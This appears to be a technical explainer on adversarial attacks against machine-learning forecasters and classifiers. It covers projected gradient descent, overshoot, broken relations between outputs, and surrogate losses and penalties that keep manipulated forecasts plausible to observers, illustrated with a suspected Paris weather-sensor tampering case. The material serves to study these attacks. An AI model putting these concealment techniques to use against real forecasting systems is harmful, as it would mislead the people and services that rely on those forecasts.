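# Why attacks on machine-learning models can produce implausible outputs, and how surrogate losses keep manipulated predictions inconspicuous

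## What does an attacker optimise, and who sees the result?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input, chosen to produce the prediction the attacker wants. The best-known attacks target image classifiers, where the change is often too faint for a person to notice and the prediction is a single label. Many models predict something larger, such as a label for every pixel of a street scene, the weather over a continent, or the path of a cyclone. An attacker who pushes one number in such a prediction as far as possible often distorts the rest as well, and anyone who looks at the whole prediction can tell that something is wrong. Some published attacks therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a substitute objective that also takes into account how ordinary the output looks.

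### The Charles de Gaulle readings

A suspected fraud from outside machine learning illustrates the problem. In April 2026, temperature readings from a station run by the French weather service, Météo-France, at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport jumped on two evenings. Air traffic depends on the station's data, and the betting site Polymarket was then also using them to settle bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the reading on 15 April peaked at 18.8 °C in the late afternoon and fell to 16.9 °C, then rose to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Humidity dropped sharply at about the same time. The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket* reports that the temperature reading was back at its earlier level half an hour after the peak. A jump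 of about four degrees on 6 April had also set that day's maximum.

Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-risk company, had set an alert on his phone for extreme swings. He told the paper that he had seen "an isolated jump, at one single station, early in the evening". Members of the French weather forum Infoclimat noticed it too. Bets on the two days' maximum temperatures totalled about US$1.4 million, and each day's volume was more than double what Paris temperature contracts usually drew that month.

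Accounts of the winning bets differ. The Straits Times describes a trader who made more than $21,000 on 15 April by betting that 18 °C would not be the day's high. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, describe winnings of $20,000 that day on a reading of 22 °C. To win a bet on 22 °C, a manipulator would have needed the thermometer to reach that temperature. Any maximum other than 18 °C would have won the bet against 18 °C, so most of the five-degree jump that people noticed would have been unnecessary.

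Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data-processing system. DL News reports that it based the complaint on physical findings on one of its instruments and an analysis of the sensor data. From 19 April, Polymarket settled its Paris contracts with readings from another airport, Le Bourget. The prosecutor's office in Bobigny was handling the case in April. The latest official source is ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice of 17 July in which the French gambling regulator explains why it ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. According to the notice, the cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and entrusted it to OFAC, the national office against cybercrime. ANJ writes only that weather sensors "may have been hacked", but Open's *Stangata su Polymarket, anche la Francia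 blocca la piattaforma di scommesse* (2026) links the investigation to Charles de Gaulle by name. Polymarket said in a statement on the blocking order that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. Clubic's *L’arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026), from late April, reported no arrest, and no arrest or charge appears to have become public since. Tampering is still only suspected, and how it might have been done is unknown.

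If the suspicion is right, someone interfered with a thermometer, and the false number was a measurement, not a prediction. Nobody attacked a machine-learning model, so the case is useful only for showing how an implausible value exposes a manipulation.

Suspicion came almost entirely from the combination of readings rather than the size of any one of them. A temperature of 21.9 °C is normal for Paris in April, but one station recorded it in the evening, twelve minutes after recording 16.9 °C. Air that warms without gaining moisture drops in relative humidity, so the plunge in humidity fits a source of heat close to the sensor. It would also fit a heat burst, a rare natural event in which dry air sinks out of a dying thunderstorm and warms the air near the ground within minutes. But heat bursts usually come with strong gusts, and Clubic reports that on 6 April the other stations registered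 no similar rise in temperature and no change of wind.

The outcome also depended on who was looking. Polymarket needed only the day's maximum to settle a bet, and judged by that number alone, the manipulation (if it was one) worked. Hallali and the forum members looked at the whole series, minute by minute, and compared it with other stations. Aakash Gupta, an analyst cited by Clubic, said that once the market's primary source is corrupt, the market has no internal way to check the number against reality.

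### Objective, budget and gradient

In the machine-learning setting the same ingredients have standard names. A trained model is a function f. It takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph or a set of measurements of the atmosphere, and returns a prediction f(x). The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation δ to the input, and the model then computes f(x + δ). A perturbation budget ε caps the size of the change:

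‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the overall size of the changes to the input. Under the maximum norm, a very common choice, no entry of the input may change by more than ε. Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes may not exceed ε, so a few entries may change a lot if the others hardly change.

The attacker also needs an objective: a number, computed from the prediction, that grows as the attack succeeds. Against a classifier it is usually some measure of how badly the model does on the correct label. Against a forecast it can be the target quantity itself, such as the predicted temperature in one city. Write q for the operation that picks this number out of the whole prediction. Direct optimisation is then the problem

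maximise q(f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The budget restricts the input, and only q refers to the output. Every value in the forecast except the chosen temperature is therefore unconstrained.

The standard procedure for solving problems of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). The name comes from minimisation; an attacker who maximises takes the same steps uphill. Each round has three:

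1. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the input. This is a list with one number per input entry, giving the rate at which the objective would change if that entry alone moved slightly.
2. Move δ a short distance α in the direction that raises the objective. Under the maximum norm, attackers usually keep only the sign of each gradient entry and move every entry by the same amount, up or down.
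3. If δ now exceeds the budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that does not. Under the maximum norm this means cutting each entry back to the range from −ε to ε.

In one line, with Π for the projection in the third step:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign ∇q(f(x + δ)) )

For example, suppose a model has two inputs and the target quantity is 3x₁ − 2x₂, with a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.04. The gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, so each round raises the first input by 0.04 and lowers the second by 0.04. After two rounds, δ is (0.08, −0.08). A third round would take it to (0.12, −0.12), but the projection cuts it back to (0.1, −0.1), where it stays. The target quantity has then risen by 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5, the most this budget allows.

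For any linear model, the largest possible rise is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so small changes to many inputs can add up to a large effect. If there are 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the budget is again 0.1, each input contributes at most 0.001, but together they can move the target by 10. Neural networks are not linear, but many of them behave almost linearly over short distances, which is one explanation of why tiny perturbations can have large effects. Since the gradient of a network changes from point to point, PGD has to recompute it in every round, often for tens of rounds and from several random starting points. It finds a strong perturbation, but there is generally no proof that it is the strongest.

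The first step assumes a lot about the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient exactly with the same algorithm that developers use in training. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or just a final label. If the outputs are detailed enough, the attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering each entry of the input slightly and comparing the two predictions. An input with 10,000 entries takes 20,000 queries per round. Estimates from random directions need fewer queries but are noisier. Alternatively, the attacker can train an imitation of the system and compute gradients from that.

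A successful white-box attack shows that a harmful perturbation exists within the budget, but it is much weaker evidence that an outsider could find one. Neither kind of access lets an attacker insert δ into the data that the model receives in operation. For a weather model, which draws on measurements from many separate instruments, inserting δ may well be harder than finding it.

### Concealment at the input and at the output

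Someone may detect an attack by noticing that the input has changed or by finding the prediction hard to believe. The budget ε limits the first risk only roughly, because a norm is a crude measure of what a person or a filter would notice. The second risk depends on output plausibility, meaning how well a prediction fits what its observer would expect from an unattacked model. A small change to the input can still produce an implausible prediction.

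What connects the two ends is the model's sensitivity. If a constant L satisfies

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖

for every perturbation, then a budget of ε limits the change in the output to Lε. The bound is worth something when L is small. For the linear model with 10,000 inputs L is 100 under the maximum norm, so a change of 0.1 that nobody would notice at the input can become a change of 10 at the output. If the output is a temperature in degrees, people will notice that.

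A conspicuous change to the input can also produce a plausible output, because models discard most of the information in their inputs and many different inputs lead to nearly the same prediction. A large, garish patch in a photograph may be obvious to anyone who sees the picture, while the label map that the model makes from it shows an ordinary street with one object missing. Whether the patch exposes the attack depends on whether anybody looks at the photograph. Forecasters read maps and time series, and rarely have reason to look at the raw numbers that a model started from. In a fully automated system, perhaps nobody looks at either the input or the output unless an engineer has built in a check.

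A plausible output can also be far from the truth and from f(x), the model's prediction without the attack, which the observer normally never sees. Suppose that an untouched model would forecast 24 °C for a city and the attacked one forecasts 31 °C. If the attacked forecast also warms the surrounding region to match, with consistent pressure and wind, a forecaster who has only this map may find nothing wrong. A forecaster who also has yesterday's forecast for the same day, or a second model, has a better chance of noticing the attack.

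This problem hardly arises when the output is a single class label. If an attacker makes a road-sign classifier output "speed limit" instead of "stop", the result is a label the system produces routinely, and it has no parts that could contradict one another. To find the mistake, an observer has to check the photograph or know from another source which sign is there. An unusually low confidence score might raise doubt, but attackers can often increase the confidence too. Researchers studying classifiers could therefore put most of their effort into keeping δ small, without worrying about whether the output looked plausible.

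A structured output, a prediction made of many related values, is different because most combinations of values never occur. If each cell in a map of 100 by 100 cells carries one of ten labels, there are 10 to the power of 10,000 possible maps, and nearly all of them look like random noise. Only a tiny share resemble a street, with a continuous road and cars that have edges. An attacker who changes some cells and ignores the others will very likely produce a map outside that share. Similarly, neighbouring points in a temperature field rarely differ by ten degrees unless a mountain or a front lies between them, and a storm cannot be in two distant places within an hour. An observer can check each of these regularities without knowing the right answer, just as Hallali could see without a second thermometer that a rise of five degrees in twelve minutes at Charles de Gaulle was odd.

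Off-target changes are changes to parts of the output that the attacker did not need to alter. How much they matter to the attacker depends on what the observer usually looks at. If only a program uses the forecast, reading one temperature to trigger a payment, these changes make no difference until a meteorologist also looks at the map.

### What "surrogate" means here

The term "surrogate loss" predates the attacks that keep their outputs plausible, and it originally meant something different. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model is doing, and training means reducing it. For a classifier with two classes, the natural choice is the classification error. If the margin m is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong, the error is 0 for positive m and 1 otherwise. This error can't guide training because its gradient is zero everywhere except at m = 0, where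 the error jumps. For example, it stays at 1 when the margin improves from −0.3 to −0.2. Practitioners therefore minimise a smoother loss, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m), which falls from 1.3 to 1.2 over the same improvement, or the logistic loss log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For well-chosen surrogates, a theorem shows that minimising the surrogate also minimises the classification error, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

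Attackers adopted this usage. To make a classifier fail, they cannot follow the gradient of the classification error, for the reason just given, so they increase a smooth training loss such as cross-entropy instead.

Attacks on structured outputs can use a surrogate loss for a different reason. The predicted temperature in a city is a smooth function of the input, so PGD can raise it directly, but this leads to a forecast that nobody would believe. The attacker therefore switches to a surrogate that also keeps the output plausible, which can be done in several ways. The old theorem does not carry over, because a perturbation that scores better on this surrogate may well move the target quantity less. The attacker accepts that loss in exchange for a result that passes inspection. Both reasons can apply at once. When the attacker wants a particular label for a particular pixel, the surrogate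 has to supply a usable gradient and also keep the map unremarkable.

A surrogate model is an imitation of the real system, which an attacker with black-box access may train on pairs of inputs and outputs collected from that system. The attacker runs PGD on the imitation and tries the resulting perturbation on the original. Perturbations often carry over from one model to another, but not reliably. A surrogate model replaces f, whereas a surrogate loss replaces the objective, and an attack may use either without the other. For example, an attacker who knows every weight of a weather model does not need an imitation but may still want a surrogate loss. An attacker who maximises a city's temperature on an imitation is using a surrogate model but still optimising directly.

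## Why does maximising a target quantity produce outputs that look wrong?

Direct optimisation makes a prediction look wrong in two ways. First, it overshoots. Maximisation has no stopping point, so PGD keeps raising the target quantity for as long as the budget allows, even when half the change would have been enough for the attacker. Second, it breaks relations between outputs, because the objective contains only the target quantity and the model's weights determine how all the other values move. The suspicious readings at Charles de Gaulle had both problems, since they jumped at a single station and by more than at least one of the reported bets needed.

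Either problem can occur without the other. A linear model is enough to derive both.

### Overshoot

Let the model be y = Wx. Here x is the list of inputs, y is the list of outputs, and W is a table of weights with one row per output and one column per input. The attacker wants to raise cᵀy, a weighted sum of the outputs in which the list c supplies the weights. If the goal is the temperature in a single city, c is 1 in that city's place and 0 everywhere else. (The superscript ᵀ turns a column into a row and, for a table such as W, swaps rows and columns.)

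A perturbation δ changes the goal from cᵀWx to

cᵀW(x + δ) = cᵀWx + (Wᵀc)ᵀδ

The attacker controls only the last term, in which each entry of δ is multiplied by the matching entry of Wᵀc and the products are added up. Wᵀc is the gradient that PGD computes in its first step, and for a linear model it is the same at every input. A sum of this kind equals the Euclidean norm of one list, times the norm of the other, times the cosine of the angle between them. For a given size of δ it is therefore largest when δ points exactly along Wᵀc. Under a Euclidean budget ε, the best perturbation is

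δ* = ε Wᵀc / ‖Wᵀc‖

and it raises the goal by

ε ‖Wᵀc‖

The gain grows in proportion to the perturbation budget ε, without limit. An attacker who needs a rise of g could get it with a perturbation of size g/‖Wᵀc‖, but the maximisation problem does not include g. The size of the output change depends instead on ε, which the attacker normally chooses by considering only the input.

The same holds for other norms. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows that the worst perturbation of a linear regression's inputs raises its absolute error by the budget times the size of the weights, measured in the "dual" of the attacker's norm. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. The dual of the maximum norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which produced the rise of 10 in the earlier example with 10,000 inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing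 Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the maximum-norm case to explain why attacks work.

Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, illustrate the missing stopping point with house valuations. A surveyor uses a model to value houses from details the owners supply. Two houses are identical except that one is 1 km from the nearest station and the other is 4 km away. The model values the nearer one at £500,000. The owner of the other house could get the same valuation by claiming to be 1 km away, but an owner who wants the highest valuation will claim to live next to the station, and the surveyor will easily spot the lie. The absurd number here is an input, but the reason is the same. The attacker in their formal model instead aims at a target valuation and gains nothing by going past it.

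Overshoot also occurs in highly nonlinear models. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's weather model GenCast in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*. As they allowed more noise, the average shift in the forecast kept growing, well past the threshold for extreme weather. When they tried to hide a heat wave by minimising the temperature, the forecast became unnaturally cool.

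### Broken relations

The perturbation δ* changes the whole list of outputs by

Wδ* = ε WWᵀc / ‖Wᵀc‖

If the target is a single output, each entry of WWᵀc is the dot product of one row of W with the target's row. Outputs that use the same inputs as the target rise with it if their signs match and fall if their signs are opposite. Outputs that share no inputs with the target don't change. In a model that labels street scenes, these off-target changes can cause wrong labels elsewhere in the picture.

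The resulting shift in the outputs may not match the way they normally vary together. Suppose that under ordinary conditions the inputs have the covariance matrix S, which records how much each input varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The outputs of the linear model then have the covariance matrix WSWᵀ. On days when the target is unusually high, the other outputs are displaced too, and the best linear estimate of their displacement is proportional to WSWᵀc. An attack instead moves them by a multiple of WWᵀc, without the S. The two directions agree if all inputs vary independently and by the same amount. Atmospheric measurements do not vary like that, since air temperatures at neighbouring points usually rise and fall together. Under the Euclidean budget, however, a change at one isolated point counts the same as any other change of the same size, even if the resulting combination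 of inputs never occurs.

A model can therefore reproduce the normal relations and still break them under attack. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GraphCast, a neural weather model, carries forward an ensemble, meaning a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Over a month of runs with real observations, GraphCast matched a physics-based model in the spread of the ensemble and in how its values varied together, except near the top of the model, where spurious correlations degraded the results. The observations and earlier forecasts made the differences between those starting states realistic, but an attacker's perturbation need not resemble any of those differences.

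The learned weights may also be wrong in ways that ordinary forecasts do not reveal. In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained four neural networks to imitate a simulation of convection in a fluid. They chose the mean temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead as the target quantity and compared each network's gradient with the simulation's, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity averaged about 0.8 for the best network, about 0.5 for another, and only about 0.3 for the remaining two, one of which had the second-lowest forecast error of the four. An attacker who follows such a gradient partly exploits connections between input and target that do not exist in the fluid.

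Full-scale weather models have similar faults. *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation* (Tian, Holdaway and Kleist, 2024) examined the gradients of GraphCast and of NeuralGCM, a hybrid that computes the large-scale flow from physical equations and the rest with neural networks. *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024) describes the behaviour found in that study as unphysical, particularly in vertical cross-sections. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a comparison with a conventional weather model showed that GraphCast kept a spurious sensitivity at the point of the perturbation and exaggerated the influence of moisture by a factor of about ten. But the evidence is mixed. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (Whittaker and Di Luca, 2025) cites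 a study of the cyclone Xynthia in which a learned model's gradients closely resembled those of a physical one. All of this research concerns weather prediction rather than attacks, so we can only guess how much faulty gradients add to what an observer would see in an attacked forecast.

### An example with two towns

Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature anomalies, the differences from normal for the date, in two neighbouring towns. The anomalies in each town have a standard deviation of 3 °C, so about two days in three are within 3 °C of normal. The correlation between the towns is 0.9, so when one is unusually warm, the other nearly always is too. Without an attack, the model forecasts (0, 0), a normal day in both towns.

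The model has one input for each of two towns. Each town's forecast depends only on its own input and changes by 12 °C per unit. The attacker can change the inputs by at most 1 in Euclidean norm. The attacker wants the first town to look hot, and raising its forecast by 6 °C would be enough.

In the notation above, W has 12 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and c is (1, 0). Then Wᵀc is (12, 0), its norm is 12, and the best perturbation is (1, 0). The forecast becomes (12, 0), so the first value rises by twice as much as the attacker needed, while the neighbouring value doesn't change.

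To say how strange this forecast is, an observer needs a measure that covers both towns at once. The Mahalanobis distance, which goes back to the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, is a common choice. It measures how far a point lies from the average, in units of the normal variation in that particular direction. The same number of degrees therefore counts for little in a direction in which the values often move, and for a lot in one in which they hardly ever do. For an output y with average μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

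D² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

For the two towns, the average is 0, each variance is 3² = 9, and the covariance is 0.9 × 3 × 3 = 8.1. With these numbers the formula becomes

D² = (y₁ / 3)² + (y₂ − 0.9y₁)² / 1.71

The first term measures how unusual the first town's anomaly is by itself. The second compares the second town's anomaly with 0.9y₁, the value expected from the first town's anomaly. The number 1.71 is 9 × (1 − 0.9²), the variance of the second town's anomaly once the first is known. If the anomalies follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 9.21 on one day in a hundred, so an observer might treat any higher value as suspicious.

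| Forecast (°C) | Size of input change | D² from the first town's anomaly | D² from the mismatch | Total D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0) | 1.00 | 16.0 | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| (6, 0) | 0.50 | 4.0 | 17.1 | 21.1 |
| (6, 5.4) | 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

Direct optimisation gives 84.2, about nine times the limit. Most of this comes from the mismatch between the towns. Overshoot makes the mismatch worse, because an observer who sees a hotter first town expects its neighbour to be hotter too.

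An attacker who stops at 6 °C needs only half the input change and reduces D² to 21.1, which is still more than twice the limit. Under the normal distribution, a pair of values this unusual would occur about once in a century of daily forecasts. Neither value is remarkable by itself. The first town is two standard deviations from its mean, and a deviation at least that large occurs on about one day in twenty. The second town is exactly at its mean. An observer who checked the towns separately would probably accept the forecast. D² would fall below the limit only if the attacker reduced the rise in the first town to less than 4 °C, which would be too small to serve the attack's purpose.

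If the attacker also warms the neighbour by 5.4 °C, the mismatch disappears and D² falls to 4.0, a value that ordinary weather exceeds on about one day in seven. This requires a larger input change, 0.50 for the first town and 0.45 for the second, with a Euclidean size of √(0.50² + 0.45²), or 0.67. Warming the neighbour by only 2.5 °C still keeps D² within the limit, at 8.9, and reduces the input change to 0.54. An attacker who uses the whole budget of 1 and keeps the natural ratio between the towns reaches about (8.9, 8.0), with a D² of 8.8, which is also within the limit. The rise in the first town is then about a quarter smaller than under direct optimisation.

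In this example, the input is as unusual as the output. If the two inputs account for all the variation in the forecasts, each must have a standard deviation of 0.25, and their correlation must be 0.9. Changing only one input by 0.50 then gives a D² of 21.1, the same as for the resulting forecast. For any linear model, the Mahalanobis distance of the perturbation is at least as large as that of the output change it causes. The attack stays within its input budget only because the budget uses Euclidean distance, which ignores how the inputs normally vary together.

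Real outputs are harder to judge than temperatures in two towns. A map with thousands of values has a covariance matrix with millions of entries, which an observer has to estimate from limited data. The limit for D² rises with the number of values. Weather also departs from the normal distribution. For example, a front between the towns can produce a real 6 °C difference.

### Where the linear account fails

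The derivation assumes that doubling the perturbation doubles the response. In the convection simulation that Chen and colleagues used, this was a good approximation for most of the perturbation sizes they tried and was noticeably wrong only for the largest. The assumption has less support for image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave so linearly, but tests on real networks in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. Such networks are linear only piece by piece. Ordinary inputs and their attacked versions lay on different pieces, and the networks were markedly less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

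PGD can still overshoot when the formula for δ* is no longer exact, because it follows the local gradient in place of Wᵀc. The target may peak before the budget runs out, but until then nothing in the objective makes PGD stop at the value the attacker needs.

Saturation limits overshoot more directly. A saturating output changes quickly at first and then levels off as the input keeps moving. Suppose the first town's forecast were 10 tanh(1.2x), which also rises by 12 °C per unit of input at the start but can never exceed 10 °C. A budget of 1 would then raise the forecast by 8.3 °C instead of 12 °C, and a budget of 2 would add only another 1.5 °C. But the ceiling depends on how the network works rather than on what an observer would believe, so 8.3 °C is still more than the attacker needed. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers also tend to keep networks away from the flat part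 of such curves because training is harder there.

Broken relations between outputs can't explain why a forecast looks wrong if the model can produce only outputs that keep their usual relation. Suppose both towns depend on a single input for the whole region, which raises the first forecast by 12 °C per unit and the second by 10.8 °C. Direct optimisation with a budget of 1 now gives (12, 10.8). The two forecasts agree perfectly, although the attacker did nothing to make them agree, and the D² of 16.0 comes entirely from overshoot. If the attacker stopped at 6 °C, the forecast would be (6, 5.4) and would look normal.

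Whittaker and Di Luca have come close to testing this on a realistic model, although their study is climate research, not an attack. They asked how much worse the June 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest could have been. They started NeuralGCM eight days before the peak and used gradient descent to adjust the starting state to raise the region's average temperature over the last five days of an 11-day run. A penalty kept the changes to the starting state small, and the objective included no output other than this temperature. For comparison, they ran the model 75 times with random variations in its learned physics.

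The optimised run with 50 steps peaked at 37.0 °C and the one with 75 steps at 38.9 °C, both hotter than any of the 75 comparison runs. The heat wave's intensity, measured by how far temperatures exceeded a local threshold, was up to 3.7 °C above that of the most extreme comparison run. Wind, humidity and sea-level pressure stayed within the range of the comparison runs. Humidity and the east–west wind were near the low end of that range, as expected in a heat wave, and the high-pressure system above the region grew stronger. The optimisation seems to have overshot on temperature without breaking the relations between variables, which is plausible for a model that computes the large-scale flow from physical equations.

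The evidence has gaps, though. Whittaker and Di Luca compared each variable with its own range, and the forecast (6, 0) for the two towns would pass that check too. They recommend running the altered starting states in a conventional weather model to show how much of the result is specific to NeuralGCM. The alterations were also fairly large, up to about 5 °C in temperature, though this is less than the largest variation in the comparison runs. When the optimisation steps were too large, the starting state changed a lot without a matching rise in temperature, and some runs failed.

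GenCast has learned to generate states that resemble past weather, although it does not solve physical equations. When Imgrund and colleagues minimised the rainfall it predicted from a cyclone, the forecast storm died out plausibly over the sea. But the same model and method also produced the unnaturally cool forecast in place of a heat wave, so an attacker cannot rely on the model alone to keep the output believable.

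## What can be optimised instead?

An attacker who wants a believable output has to include believability in the objective. Most ways of doing this fit one general form:

minimise A(f(x + δ)) + λ R(f(x + δ)) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A measures how far the output is from the attacker's goal, R measures how implausible it is, and the penalty weight λ sets how much R counts. PGD works as before, except that it now minimises the loss. Direct optimisation is the special case in which A is −q and λ is zero.

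Both terms depend on the output. Some published objectives look the same but penalise the input instead. For example, *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) attacks weather models with a weighted penalty on changes to the input data. Such a penalty helps to hide the perturbation, but it doesn't make the forecast more believable.

### A target value instead of a maximum

The simplest remedy for overshoot is to aim at a value τ for the target quantity:

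A = (q(f(x + δ)) − τ)²

There is no penalty R. Any move past τ raises A again, so PGD has a place to stop.

Optimising A still breaks relations between outputs because its gradient, 2(q − τ)∇q, is a multiple of the gradient that direct optimisation follows. If PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, it takes the same steps as direct optimisation until the target quantity q reaches τ. The rest of the output changes in the same pattern, only less, which is how the two towns got the suspicious forecast (6, 0). Steps of fixed size also make q jump back and forth across τ, so the attacker has to shorten them towards the end. An attacker who would accept any value above τ can instead use max(0, τ − q)², which is zero when q is at least τ.

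Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, used a target value against models that predict a time series one step at a time. Such a model produces a probability distribution for the next value, draws a value from it, feeds that value back in and repeats. Many runs give many possible futures. The attacker picks a statistic χ of the future, such as the return on a share after ten days, and steers its average towards a target t:

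minimise φ(E[χ(y)], t) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is a future sampled from the model given the changed input, E is the average over such futures, and φ is a distance between two numbers.

The average has no simple formula, so the attacker has to estimate it from random draws, and PGD needs a gradient through those draws. The method that worked best was to write each draw as the predicted mean plus the predicted standard deviation times a random number that doesn't depend on the input. Once the attacker fixes these random numbers, each future is a differentiable function of δ. An alternative that doesn't use the model's internal gradients gave noisier estimates and weaker attacks.

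In the stock-market experiments, the model received 241 daily prices and predicted the next ten. It classified a share as "buy" or "sell" when the 95% confidence interval of the estimated return lay entirely above or below a threshold. The interval was about 0.01 wide, and Dang-Nhu and colleagues set their target 0.03 beyond the threshold to move the whole interval past it. In a second experiment, a perturbation equivalent to changing 100 prices by 0.16% each was enough to make a trading strategy lose money. Its targets reversed the returns that actually followed, which a real attacker could not know in advance.

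The model predicted household electricity use for the next 24 hours from the previous 168. The target was 50% above or below the model's estimate for the 18th hour. With ε = 1.0, the attack lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test series. In the published examples, the attacked curve stays close to the original for the first few hours and then falls well below it. Dang-Nhu and colleagues describe the intended forecasts as abnormally high or low, and were not trying to produce a believable curve. A target value prevents the attack from overshooting, but the attacker can still choose an absurd target.

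### A complete target output

The attacker can specify every value of the output, not just one. With Y* for the complete target, the objective is

A = ‖f(x + δ) − Y*‖²

If the target Y* is plausible and the attack reaches it, neither overshoot nor broken relations can occur. *Fre-CW* (2025) attacks time-series models with such a target, a predetermined sequence of future values. In *Forecasting Fails* (2025), the attacker changes a weather model's starting state to steer the predicted path of an extreme event, such as a hurricane, towards a chosen outcome.

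Y* can come from real data, for instance a weather map from another day. Its values are consistent with each other because they occurred together, but they may still conflict with what the observer knows about today, such as the forecast for the hours before. Such a map also specifies thousands of values that don't matter to the attacker, and matching them uses part of the budget.

Alternatively, the attacker can create a target by editing the model's own prediction. Deng and colleagues add a chosen change at the targeted locations and times and keep the original forecast everywhere else. This keeps the target close to the original forecast, but it may put a sharp edge around the edited region. An attack that reaches the target perfectly will reproduce that edge.

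PGD also cannot reach many targets within the budget, and then it ends with a compromise. Suppose the model forecasts a storm in one place and Y* has the same storm somewhere else. If the model responds roughly linearly, a half-successful attack produces two storms of half the strength, which is less believable than either the original forecast or the target.

### A penalty on off-target change

An attacker who cares about a few outputs can leave them to A and use R to hold the others still. If S is the set of targeted outputs, the penalty is

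R = Σ (fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x))², summed over all outputs i outside S

This removes the wrong labels or stray warm spots that direct optimisation leaves in other parts of the output.

This method overlaps with the edited target. If Y* equals the model's own prediction outside S, the squared distance to Y* is the sum of the error inside S and R, which corresponds to λ = 1. A separate λ lets the attacker give R more or less weight.

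The choice of weight matters in practice. Deng and colleagues tested three earlier attack methods on a precipitation model and measured the error inside and outside the target region separately. A larger budget brought the forecast closer to the target inside the region but increased the error outside it, even though the attacks' target covered every location. This can happen when the loss is summed over all locations, because a large improvement in one place can outweigh small errors in many others.

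The penalty makes sense only if the other outputs should stay the same. This is often true for a map of labels, since the label of a car at one end of a street doesn't depend on the label of a pedestrian at the other. It isn't true for temperatures near the target, because a believable forecast would also change in neighbouring places, and a strong penalty prevents that. An attacker can exempt a zone around the target from the penalty, but then has to decide how wide the zone should be and how the outputs inside it should behave.

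### A penalty on unusual outputs

R can instead measure how far the output lies from the range that the model normally produces or that physics allows. It can be D², the squared Mahalanobis distance of the output from the average, or −log p(y), where y is the output and p is a probability model that the attacker has trained on past outputs. The attacker can also add a separate term for a physical limit. If neighbouring temperatures should differ by at most b, the attacker adds max(0, |yᵢ − yⱼ| − b)² for each pair of neighbours, which is zero while the limit holds.

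These penalties address broken relations directly because they allow the neighbours to move with the target. They also limit overshoot because they penalise extreme values even when those values are consistent with one another.

Their weakness is that R covers only what the attacker thought to measure. A limit on differences between neighbours doesn't detect a forecast that is smooth but ten degrees too warm. The Mahalanobis distance is smallest at the average, so a heavy weight on it pulls the output towards average weather, even on a day when an untouched model would have predicted a storm. A learned p can also misjudge some outputs. PGD follows the gradient of p as well as that of the forecasting model, so it may find outputs that score as ordinary under p but that a meteorologist would consider unusual.

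### Softer targets and unequal weights

The remaining option changes how A adds up its errors:

A = Σ wᵢ ℓ(fᵢ(x + δ), tᵢ)

Here ℓ is a loss for a single output, tᵢ is the target for output i, and wᵢ is its weight.

Softening changes the target tᵢ. Suppose an attacker wants to change a pixel's label from "pedestrian" to "road". The usual target is a probability of 1 for "road", so the cross-entropy −log p keeps falling as the predicted probability p rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and beyond. PGD therefore keeps pushing a pixel that has already changed its label, and its confidence overshoots. If the target is instead 0.8 for "road" and 0.2 for "pedestrian", the cross-entropy is lowest at those probabilities. Reweighting changes the weight wᵢ. If 50 pixels show the pedestrian and 10,000 show everything else, an unweighted sum mostly measures the 10,000. The attacker can give the 50 pixels more weight,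 or set a pixel's weight to zero once it has the desired label.

A soft target leaves less room for error. If the target is 0.55 against 0.45 and the attack falls slightly short, the predicted label doesn't change. Weights apply to each output separately, so they can't encode that two outputs belong together.

### Penalty or hard constraint

All of these penalties let the attacker trade plausibility against success. An attacker can also set a limit ρ on implausibility:

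minimise A(f(x + δ)) over all δ with R(f(x + δ)) ≤ ρ and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

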